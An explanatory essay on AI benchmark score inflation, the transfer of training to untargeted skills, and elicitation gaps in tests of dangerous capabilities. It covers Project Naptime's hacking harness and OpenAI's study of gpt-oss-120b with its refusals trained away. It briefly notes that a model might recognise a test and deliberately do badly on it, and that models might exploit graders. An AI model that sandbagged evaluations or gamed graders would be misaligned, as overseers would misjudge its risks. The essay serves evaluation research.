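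Two separate sets of benchmarks don't share a scale, so the researchers used an anchor, a benchmark included in both sets to fix the units. They repeated the comparison with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported set. The paper calls this a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth, or between two and three months.

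To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers randomly divided the benchmarks in two 100 times for each anchor and measured the gap between the halves. The p-value, which is the share of random divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across the anchors and averaged 0.22. All of these values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test found no statistically significant evidence of inflation.

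This is weak evidence that inflation is absent, because a test on only nineteen benchmarks can easily miss a real effect. If the random gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, the average p-value implies a standard error between 0.10 and 0.16 units. The data would then be consistent with no difference or with a true difference of 0.3 units, which is more than six months of progress. Even 0.12 units isn't trivial near the top of the scale, where GPT-5 leads OpenAI's earlier o3 by only 0.14.

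The definition of "optimized for" also makes the comparison less clear. A benchmark that one company reported once counts the same as one that every company trains for. The nine reported benchmarks include Cybench, a test of hacking skill that a company might report to show a model's safety rather than to advertise it. The unreported benchmarks may also resemble reported ones. GSO-Bench, for example, asks models to make software run faster, and training for SWE-bench Verified might well improve scores on it. If such training inflates scores in both groups, comparing them won't reveal the inflation.

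A large difference would not have proved inflation either, because developers work hard on programming and mathematics, and models may really be better at those subjects than at the games and geography puzzles among the unreported tests. Ho and colleagues see signs of such specialization between companies. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognizing places from pictures, while several Google models show the reverse pattern. Separating inflation from specialization requires two tests of the same ability, one that developers aimed at and one they had never seen. GSM1k made this comparison possible for arithmetic.

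### How large is inflation for leading and weaker models?

Developers' efforts probably inflate the leading models' scores on a typical well-known benchmark by a few percentage points, or a few months of progress. The leading models of 2024 scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k, the crude estimate of inflation for GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified is about six points, and the difference in Ho's data is between two and three months. Some individual scores are surely more inflated, especially on old public tests or where a company submits a specially tuned version, as Meta did. This evidence doesn't cover the models of late 2026, which have had more reinforcement learning than earlier models and perhaps more chances to exploit a grader.

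Score inflation varies more among weaker models. The arithmetic retest found losses of up to 8 points, and unequal practice made a difference of 7 to 19 points among models trained with equal computing power, though part of that came from poor elicitation of the older ones. A small developer that wants attention can gain a lot from a high score on one test, and a less capable model gets more questions wrong, so memorized answers can raise its score more. A surprisingly high score from a little-known model therefore deserves more suspicion than a similar score from a leading one.

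If inflation accounts for 5 of the 30 points in the invented coding example, the model's true coding ability is 75 and the loss in practice is 25. If the dangerous ability of 50 fell by the same amount, it would be 25 in use, well above the 10 points left by the crude discount but well below the measured score of 40. Inflation this small therefore supports the four-step argument only modestly.

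## Does training toward benchmarks weaken the abilities it leaves out, or lift them?

Training toward a benchmark can inflate a model's score, but it can also change the model's actual abilities, including those the benchmark leaves out. Some of this change comes from transfer, in which training one ability improves or harms another. An ability can also fall behind because developers spend their time, data and computing power on something else. Economists studied this kind of neglect long before language models existed.

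### The economics of unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example was the dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardized tests cover.

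In the model, effort has a personal cost C to the worker, who does some of the unmeasured work willingly and without extra pay. Suppose the employer then starts to reward the measured task. As the worker puts more effort t₁ into it, the effort t₂ on the unmeasured task changes by roughly

Δt₂ = −(C₁₂ / C₂₂) × Δt₁

C₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work gets more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is how much its burden grows as the worker does more of the measured task. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and rewarding the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, each extra unit of measured effort reduces unmeasured effort by half a unit. But if doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward increases effort on both.

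If an employee's unmeasured task is essential and competes for time with the measured ones, the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores the measurements. No such contract can remove AI developers' incentive to raise benchmark scores, because investors and customers see the scores anyway. Whether benchmarks do harm therefore depends largely on whether training the measured abilities weakens or improves the others.

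Chicago's public schools give a human precedent. In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading. It also made students in three grades repeat the year if they missed minimum standards in reading and mathematics. Science and social studies carried no such consequences. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) found that reading and mathematics scores then rose sharply, two to four times as much as scores in science and social studies.

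Scores in the neglected subjects still rose, but weaker students gained less than stronger students did, which suggests that schools cut science time mainly for the students most at risk of failing. Within mathematics, success rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic questions and by 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as estimation and word problems.

Chicago students also took a state exam that didn't affect their promotion. Their scores on it kept rising but did not jump after the new policy, and once Jacob adjusted for earlier trends, the estimated effect was slightly negative. Part of the gain on the high-stakes test came from students trying harder during the test. In reading, they improved by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions but only 3.6 points on the first fifth, which suggests that fewer of them were giving up. In AI terms, this part of the gain is closer to better elicitation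 than to learning. Jacob thinks there may have been no substantial trade-off between skills, because the state scores kept rising.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI developers. It considers an evaluator who wants models that are good at everything society needs, but who knows only some of the relevant tasks. The paper proves that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best model for society, because a developer will train for the published tasks and there may always be a missing task that calls for a different model.

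Their remedy is to draw one test at random from a private collection. A developer who doesn't know what the collection contains does best by training for everything that might be in it. The shortfall from the ideal model is then at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

Here μ is how often society needs each task, and π is the developer's estimate of how likely each task is to be tested. TV is the distance between the two, from 0 when they match to 1 when they don't overlap at all. B is the largest possible difference between any two models on any task. Secrecy becomes less effective as developers see more rounds of tests, so the evaluator has to keep adding tasks. Many benchmarks publish every task and update rarely, which is about the worst policy in the model.

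Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight skills, which they estimated from 48 AI systems' answers to the exam MMLU-Pro. The evaluator knew about only four of them. The simulated developer fell well short of the ideal when the tests were published, but a well-informed developer came close to it when they were private. However, each simulated model had a fixed capacity to divide among its skills, so one skill could improve only if others got worse. The simulation therefore assumes that abilities compete instead of testing whether they do, and it didn't involve training any real models.

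### Choosing training text by its resemblance to benchmarks

Researchers at Apple trained more than 500 models for *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). The paper covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers already choose the text for this stage partly by its effect on benchmark scores, and the Apple team made that influence explicit with a method called BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking).

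The researchers started with practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU and the trivia test TriviaQA, and a sample of 10 million web documents. Software converted every question and document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers ranked the documents by their similarity to each of more than 14,000 questions, and gave each document its best rank for any question. Then they trained a simple classifier to recognize documents in the top tenth, and used it to select a tenth of the text in the whole collection.

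The main comparison used models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments). Some were trained on text aimed at the ten benchmarks, and others on text aimed at 39 different benchmarks. The baselines were trained on either unselected text or text chosen by DCLM-Baseline, an established filter that favours pages resembling popular Reddit explanations and examples of instruction-following. The team ran the whole comparison on two web collections, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC.

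| Choice of text | RefinedWeb: ten benchmarks | RefinedWeb: 39 others | Nemotron: ten benchmarks | Nemotron: 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Established filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| Aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| Aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On RefinedWeb, targeting the ten benchmarks raised their average by 1.7 points over the established filter but lowered the average on the other 39 by 2.1 points. The paper presents this as an example of Goodhart's law. Leaked answers probably don't explain the gain, because the team used only practice questions and removed RefinedWeb documents that overlapped with the test questions.

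However, the models trained on unselected text also averaged 44.2 on the 39 benchmarks. Selecting text for the ten benchmarks thus did not weaken the other abilities on average, compared with not selecting text at all. On Nemotron-CC, the other abilities gained 3.5 points, probably because much web text teaches a model very little, so almost any sensible selection is an improvement. The other abilities did worse only in comparison with a filter that improves a wider range of abilities.

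On RefinedWeb, the average hides a loss in one of the five groups that the 39 benchmarks fall into. The group for symbolic problems, such as logic puzzles and school mathematics, scored 20.8 when the team aimed at the ten benchmarks and 22.5 without selection. Scores in the other four groups rose slightly. On Nemotron-CC, the symbolic score rose too.

Aiming at a single benchmark hurt other scores much more. In shorter runs, on a tenth as much text, the team selected documents for their resemblance to PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The PIQA score rose from 78.2 without selection to 82.6, but the TriviaQA score fell from 33.7 to 17.3. Scores fell on six of the nine benchmarks the team hadn't aimed at. They rose on two sets of school science questions and on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday situation continues. These three probably draw on knowledge similar to PIQA's,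 while trivia needs facts that pages about household tasks don't contain.

Selecting text that resembled another single target, the school science test ARC-Easy, raised the MMLU score from 27.4 to 48.1. But guessing would earn about 25, so the model trained on unselected text had scored barely above chance. Some of the 21-point gain may be exam technique of the kind Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified, and in the longer runs the model trained on unselected text reached 54.6 anyway. Of the ten single targets, five raised the average over the ten benchmarks above the unselected level and five lowered it.

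Targeting more benchmarks made the benefits more reliable. As the team went from one target to five, out of a possible 39, scores on the ten standard benchmarks stayed roughly flat. Adding more targets after that raised scores, and with all 39 the average on the ten reached 60.9, compared with 56.0 for unselected text.

Narrow selection also became less attractive as models grew. For the smallest computing budgets, keeping only the top 3% of Nemotron-CC gave the best results on the ten targeted benchmarks, but at 10²³ operations the predicted best share was 30%. So even a developer who cared only about those ten benchmarks would want more varied text for a larger model. The fitted formulas imply keeping everything at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations for Nemotron-CC and about 10³⁰ for RefinedWeb, but both figures are far outside the range the team tested, so it is hard to say where the trend ends.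 The team also left out computer code and languages other than English, and did not check whether the differences survive the later stages of training.

### What mathematical training does to other skills

Developers put much of their benchmark-specific effort into those later stages. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models with strong mathematics scores. Whether a model's gains extended to other subjects correlated more closely with its training method than with its size or family.

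Huan and colleagues used two methods to train the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate, word for word, correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the model's final answer.

| Average score | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
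|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning and imitation both raised the mathematics score by more than 20 points. Imitation more than halved the average on tasks such as conversation and following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved it. The experiment included no training on programming, but reinforcement learning on mathematics still raised the programming score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9.

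Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both trained versions scored above 65. A jump that large suggests that the original model had trouble answering in the required way. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning still raises the average from 36.6 to 46.2, but imitation raises it only to 37.5.

The losses may also be smaller than they look. After imitation, the model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of spotting made-up statements, where guessing should score about 50%. The model had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring software could recognize. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be an elicitation gap, in which the model keeps an ability that the test fails to bring out.

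Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less harm because it changes the model less. A model that learns from its own attempts can keep most of its habits, but one trained to imitate another model's solutions must also adopt that model's phrasing. In their measurements, reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices less, and mostly affected words such as "But" and "So" that connect steps of an argument. A measure of changes inside the model supports the explanation less well. On the tasks with little reasoning, the shift was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for imitation, a difference too small to explain the 32-point gap in scores.

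### Tuning for one coding benchmark

Narrow tuning can fail to carry over even from one kind of programming to another, though these might seem closer than mathematics and programming. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, August 2026) examined seven public models that their makers had tuned for SWE-bench. The tuning raised their scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 percentage points.

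Shibaev's team, mostly at the software company JetBrains, built three new tests from Django, the Python project that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In the first, a model had to write a missing function from its description. In the second, it had to finish a half-written function, and in the third, find and repair a broken one. The team also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. If the tuning had made the models better programmers, it should have raised their scores on some of these tests, especially the Django ones.

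The tuned models scored lower than the original models in 18 of the 28 comparisons and higher in 10. Six of the seven tuned models got worse at repairing functions, although SWE-bench also tests code repair. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, rose from 7.0 to 40.2 on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4 to 40.1 on the Django repairs.

These results are better evidence that the gains failed to spread than that the tuning did damage. Two of the seven models sometimes ignored the required format, and one of those dropped from 52.9 to 5.9 at writing functions. Without those two models, there were 9 improvements and 11 declines, close to what chance would produce. Each model had only one attempt per problem. With 359 problems in each Django test, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so many of the changes could be noise. The models also had no tools in these tests,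 while SWE-bench tuning had prepared them to work with tools over many steps.

The results also varied by task. Six of the seven models improved at writing missing functions, by up to 4.7 points, while six got worse at finishing half-written ones. Only DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had more improvements than declines. That fits the mathematics experiment, but it is one model, and it started from a different base model than the other six.

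Shibaev and colleagues also tuned two models separately for each of the Django tasks. Scores on the chosen task rose in all six cases, by 5 to 23 points. Scores on the other Django tasks and LiveCodeBench rose in 5 cases and fell in 13.

All of these models have 7 to 32 billion parameters and were tuned for one kind of work. The leading developers train much larger models for many kinds of work. Shibaev and colleagues accept that stronger models tend to be better at most coding tasks, and think improvement across a broad range of benchmarks is better evidence of a real gain. Their study is a good reason to distrust claims that a specialist model has general coding ability, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT models have become worse at the tasks their makers don't advertise.

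### Does one general ability explain the scores?

Among large commercial models, scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together. Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Comparing old models with new ones pushes these figures up, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything.

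Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The main one, the general factor, accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive and fairly similar weight. Similarly, Ho and colleagues could predict most scores well from a single number for each model. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases, which may have made the pattern look slightly clearer than it is.

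A smaller factor, only borderline significant, separates models that are good at operating software from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models are at the software end, with several OpenAI models at the other. This fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding and agents.

The general factor could appear whether or not improving one ability lifts the others. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, every ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers have the money to work on each. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 listed results on nineteen benchmarks, and a company that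 trains for that many will probably improve on all of them, even if gains on one don't help with the others.

Untargeted abilities, including dangerous ones, rise with the rest in the deep world but stay behind in the contingent world until someone works on them. Epoch AI treats the Claudiness factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's effort on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be whether scores follow the general factor on a benchmark for an unusual ability that no developer had trained for. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which abilities are untrained.

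Controlled experiments avoid this problem, because the researchers know what they trained for. Training on mathematics alone improved programming, which could not have happened if abilities improve together only because developers train for each one. But a single general ability can't explain all the results either, because performance on trivia collapsed after selection for PIQA.

### When a left-out ability falls, lags or rises

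An ability that training doesn't target gains from transfer and loses when effort goes elsewhere, so whether it improves depends on which effect is larger. The clear declines came from narrow training, either on text selected for a single benchmark or by imitation in one subject. Broader training mostly made the left-out abilities improve less than they could have, as in the Apple experiment with ten benchmarks and in Chicago's science classes.

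Breadth helps partly because a large set of targets is more likely to include one similar to any given ability. It also makes tricks less useful. A model can do well on one test by learning its format and usual topics, but that won't help with 38 others, whereas careful reading and sound reasoning will. Closeness matters because similar skills use the same knowledge and steps. The training method can matter as much as either, since the same mathematics problems improved the model's programming under one method and harmed it under the other.

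The leading developers' training is broad, relies heavily on reinforcement learning and has growing budgets. All three make the abilities that benchmarks leave out more likely to rise than fall, though probably more slowly than the advertised ones. Those closest to the targeted abilities should rise the most. Hacking, the skill for which Claude Mythos became known, consists largely of reading and writing code, so training in programming should improve it a great deal. Persuading someone over several weeks has less in common with code, mathematics or exam questions, so training for those is less likely to improve it much.

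An ability's absolute level matters more for judging danger than how it compares with the advertised abilities. On RefinedWeb, an ability could be two points lower than it would have been with better-chosen text and still be no worse than before. An attacker can use a model that hacks well enough to break in, even if its hacking has improved more slowly than its mathematics.

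## Are untargeted abilities measured too low?

A model may hack well enough to be dangerous before any test shows it, because attackers can have better tools, more time or more patience than testers. The second step of the four-step argument is that testers put most of their effort into the abilities developers advertise, so scores for the other abilities are too low. Some tests do greatly underestimate what models can do, including tests of targeted abilities.

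### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) told early users of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail at something, Gwern could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that the user had been at fault.

A little probability theory shows how far this goes. Let e be the chance that a model with some ability passes a test of it. Let f be the chance that a model without the ability passes anyway, through luck or a flaw in the test. Then

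odds after a pass = earlier odds × e / f

odds after a failure = earlier odds × (1 − e) / (1 − f)

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the test 60% of the time, while one without it would pass 2% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 97%. A failure lowers it only to 29%, because an able model would fail this test fairly often. If better elicitation raises an able model's pass rate to 95%, a failure lowers the probability to 5%. A failure is strong evidence of inability only if the tester has good reason to think that an able model would have passed.

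Barnett and Thiergart object that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be. A model might have most of the skills a task requires and pick up the missing one from examples in a prompt. But they accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse of a current model, if the testers are better than attackers at getting results from it. Developers can give their testers an advantage by letting them retrain the model or use a version that doesn't refuse requests. This advantage mostly disappears once attackers can download or steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

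A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it, which larger budgets and better tools would not necessarily fix.

### Project Naptime

In 2024 researchers at Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In its buffer-overflow problems, a program copies data into a space in memory that is too small, and the model must find an input that exploits the mistake. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with one string of text, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. The researchers concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt hacking or defence against it.

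Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws. In June 2024, they objected that human experts find such flaws by forming a guess, testing it and trying again (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). They built Project Naptime, a harness that let the model work in a similar way. It gave the model room to reason, a code browser, a debugger for watching the program run, and a way to run Python scripts. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software checked whether the solution worked.

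They also ran a harder test in which the model had to corrupt a program's memory to make it crash. They added a tool that detects memory errors, which by itself raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32. The table compares the original way of asking with Naptime, and both methods include the detector in the memory-corruption rows.

| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Original, 1 attempt | Original, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
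|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer-overflow problems, most of the improvement came from tools and reasoning. Without them, twenty attempts raised the score only to 0.20, and all of that gain came from partial solutions, which earned half marks if the input happened to have roughly the right length.

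The top score on the harder test rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but this headline result needs more caution, partly because the 0.24 came from a different model. Glazunov and Brand also noticed that some of the programs crashed on an unexpected character, a much easier fault to trigger than the intended one. When they removed this shortcut, the top score fell to 0.58, from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For GPT-4 Turbo, Naptime then added 6 points on a single attempt, and 20 attempts without Naptime also added 6. Naptime with 20 attempts added 29, presumably because extra attempts help more when each one has a reasonable chance of success.

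The wording of the prompt mattered too. The original prompt for the buffer-overflow problems did not mention that the program had a vulnerability. Adding a sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts.

Glazunov and Brand did not think this made models ready to do security research. Every test program had a flaw, and the model knew how its input would reach the program, whereas a large part of a real researcher's work is deciding where to look. Naptime corrected a badly underestimated score on a narrow task, but models could still do much worse in practice.

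### What better tools and prompts were worth in training

It's difficult to compare a gain of 69 points on one test with a gain of 29 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much extra computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. If C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the amount needed to match its improved score without the new technique, then

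compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computing power in training. The tools therefore improved results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in computing power would have.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to a more than ninefold increase on many benchmarks. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and using a trained checker to choose one was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. When a technique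 required more training, the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they could often give only a minimum because they had no model of exactly the right size for comparison. The gains were also often narrow. OpenAI's method for teaching models to follow instructions improved performance on that task more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it gave no gain on many other language tests. One can't simply multiply the gains together, since two techniques may fix the same failures.

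By late 2026, leading models routinely reason at length and use tools. Testers now get many of the gains from 2023 without extra effort, so the elicitation gap on a competent test should be smaller than the old figures suggest.

### How long the model may work

Testers still have to choose how much computing power a model may use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect of this choice in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token limits than usual on five benchmarks, and let the models submit new answers after the first. They told the model whether each answer was correct in half the runs, and only that its answer had been saved in the other half.

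| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain from more tokens | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
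| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains are in points, averaged over the models. The last two columns overlap, so adding them would double-count. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

Raising the token limit barely helped in programming, where the usual limits are already generous and the researchers less than doubled them. On HealthBench they raised the limit more than 600-fold and gained almost nothing. The mathematics score rose by about 12 points, although mathematics is one of the most heavily targeted abilities. The size of the elicitation gap therefore depends on the usual limit and the task as well as on whether anyone trained for the ability.

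AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Hacking is one such task. On AISI's hacking tasks, a 20-fold larger compute budget raised the estimated length of task the best models could handle from about 2 hours of expert work to 14. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. If testers keep the same compute limits while models improve, they may miss more of the models' abilities each year.

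Cost is a weak excuse for low token limits, at least for a large developer. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, 70 tasks with five runs each would cost $3,500. That could be a lot for a university department but is very little for a company deciding whether to release a leading model.

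### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, so users could remove its safeguards or retrain it for harmful work. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues estimated the worst case by making the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

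In biology the improvement was sometimes large, but most of it came from stopping the model from refusing questions and letting it search the web. The released model scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer them, so the score accurately reflected its behavior but greatly understated its knowledge. The modified version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Even the modified model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

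Elicitation revealed little additional hacking ability. On the hardest set of contest problems, the modified model's gain was within the margin of error. Other elicitation methods added no more than 4 points. In simulated computer networks, every version of the model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, the original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Second, most of its failures had little to do with security, such as running out of time, misusing its tools or abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to carry out long tasks with tools, so a little extra training in hacking could not improve those skills much. This suggests that training for targeted work can also bring out an untargeted ability, leaving a smaller elicitation gap.

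A difference in starting points helps explain the contrast with Naptime. In Meta's test the model had no tools and no chance to reason, while OpenAI's starting point already included both. A large elicitation gap in an old or careless test is not a reason to expect a large gap in a good one.

Still, this is one study of one model, which did worse than OpenAI's o3 on nearly every comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training data was limited and their harness simple, so an attacker might do better. McFadyen's results suggest that a stronger model may also have more ability to bring out.

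OpenAI asked METR (2025), a non-profit group that tests AI models, to review the method. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted about half of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed the six most urgent. But it would not publish the scores at which it classifies a model as highly capable in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the modified model had not reached that level. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell how close the model came, or whether 4 more points would have changed the decision.

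### Academic tests of older models

Most academic researchers have smaller budgets than OpenAI and can't use unreleased versions of its models. The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, which found that academic papers tend to test models well behind the best available, also examined how researchers tested them. The two used a language model to find relevant papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, and extract details from them, and they checked a sample by hand. The main fields were medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning.

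Full text was available for about a quarter of the papers. Among those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Among those that tested a model that could use tools, only 5.6% stated whether it had any. Only 1.2% reported every setting that applied. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether a failure came from the model or the test. These figures don't measure how often elicitation was poor, because a researcher who doesn't mention tools may still have provided them.

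The lag also varied by field. The median scientific reasoning paper's models trailed the best public model by 3.1 points on Epoch AI's index, while the median education paper's trailed by 12.6. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrated how poor choices might accumulate with nine successive downgrades that take a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Their illustration deserves little weight because six of the nine steps are estimates. The three measured steps also involve a change to an older model, so the total isn't an elicitation gap for any single model.

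The audit also tested whether the use of old models was a major cause of pessimism. If so, papers with negative conclusions should have used models further behind the best. Their models were 0.29 points closer to the best than those in papers with positive conclusions, a difference that could easily be chance. So the literature probably describes weaker systems than readers imagine, but the audit gives no evidence that this lag explains which papers are negative.

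The audit is better evidence about AI in medicine or teaching than about dangerous capabilities, because a developer that tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a new model is testing the right model, even if it tests badly.

### What a developer gains from a low score

A higher score on a coding benchmark can help sell a model, but one on a test of weapons knowledge can make it harder to sell. The blog Planned Obsolescence imagines a chief executive who must decide whether to respond to an alarming biology result with measures such as stricter security for the weights, much more work on refusals, or even a pause in development. All of these cost money, and some would keep useful products from customers.

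This incentive can affect a company's results even if no one cheats. Its researchers can stop looking for better prompts and tools once the score is comfortably low, whereas they would keep looking if a coding score were disappointing. An outsider would find it hard to show that they had stopped too early.

Developers also have incentives not to underestimate dangerous abilities. A company would be embarrassed if it called a model harmless and outsiders then used it to break into a bank. Companies that want to secure their own systems will also pay for hacking skill, and some critics accuse developers of using frightening results as advertising. The incentive to underestimate should therefore be stronger for biological weapons, which have no legitimate market, than for hacking.

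METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven companies' safety policies addressed elicitation (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) and that those of at least five other companies did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions that written commitments may not match what companies do, and found much of the language too vague to check easily.

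Steven Adler led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare's profile of him. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argues that companies underestimate risk because they don't test versions trained specifically for a dangerous task. When he wrote the article, he found that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and that it was unclear from its public reports whether it was running them.

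The gpt-oss study is close to what Adler wanted, and its results partly support his complaint. Testing only the released model would have missed a large amount of biological knowledge. The hacking result shows that specialized training doesn't always reveal much more ability, but the training still lets testers measure what they would otherwise have to guess.

### Tests that lean upward

Some dangerous-capability tests make a model look better than it would be in an attacker's hands. One reason is that testers often count a problem as solved if any of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

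1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. In their hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues gave models 12 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Naptime's best results used 20 attempts.

When a model gets repeated attempts, failing all of them is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, but passing once is weaker evidence that it has it. In the earlier example, a model without the ability had a 2% chance of passing through luck or a flaw in the test. Over 12 independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 22%. Repetition also doesn't help a capable model that lacks an essential tool, because it will fail all 12 times.

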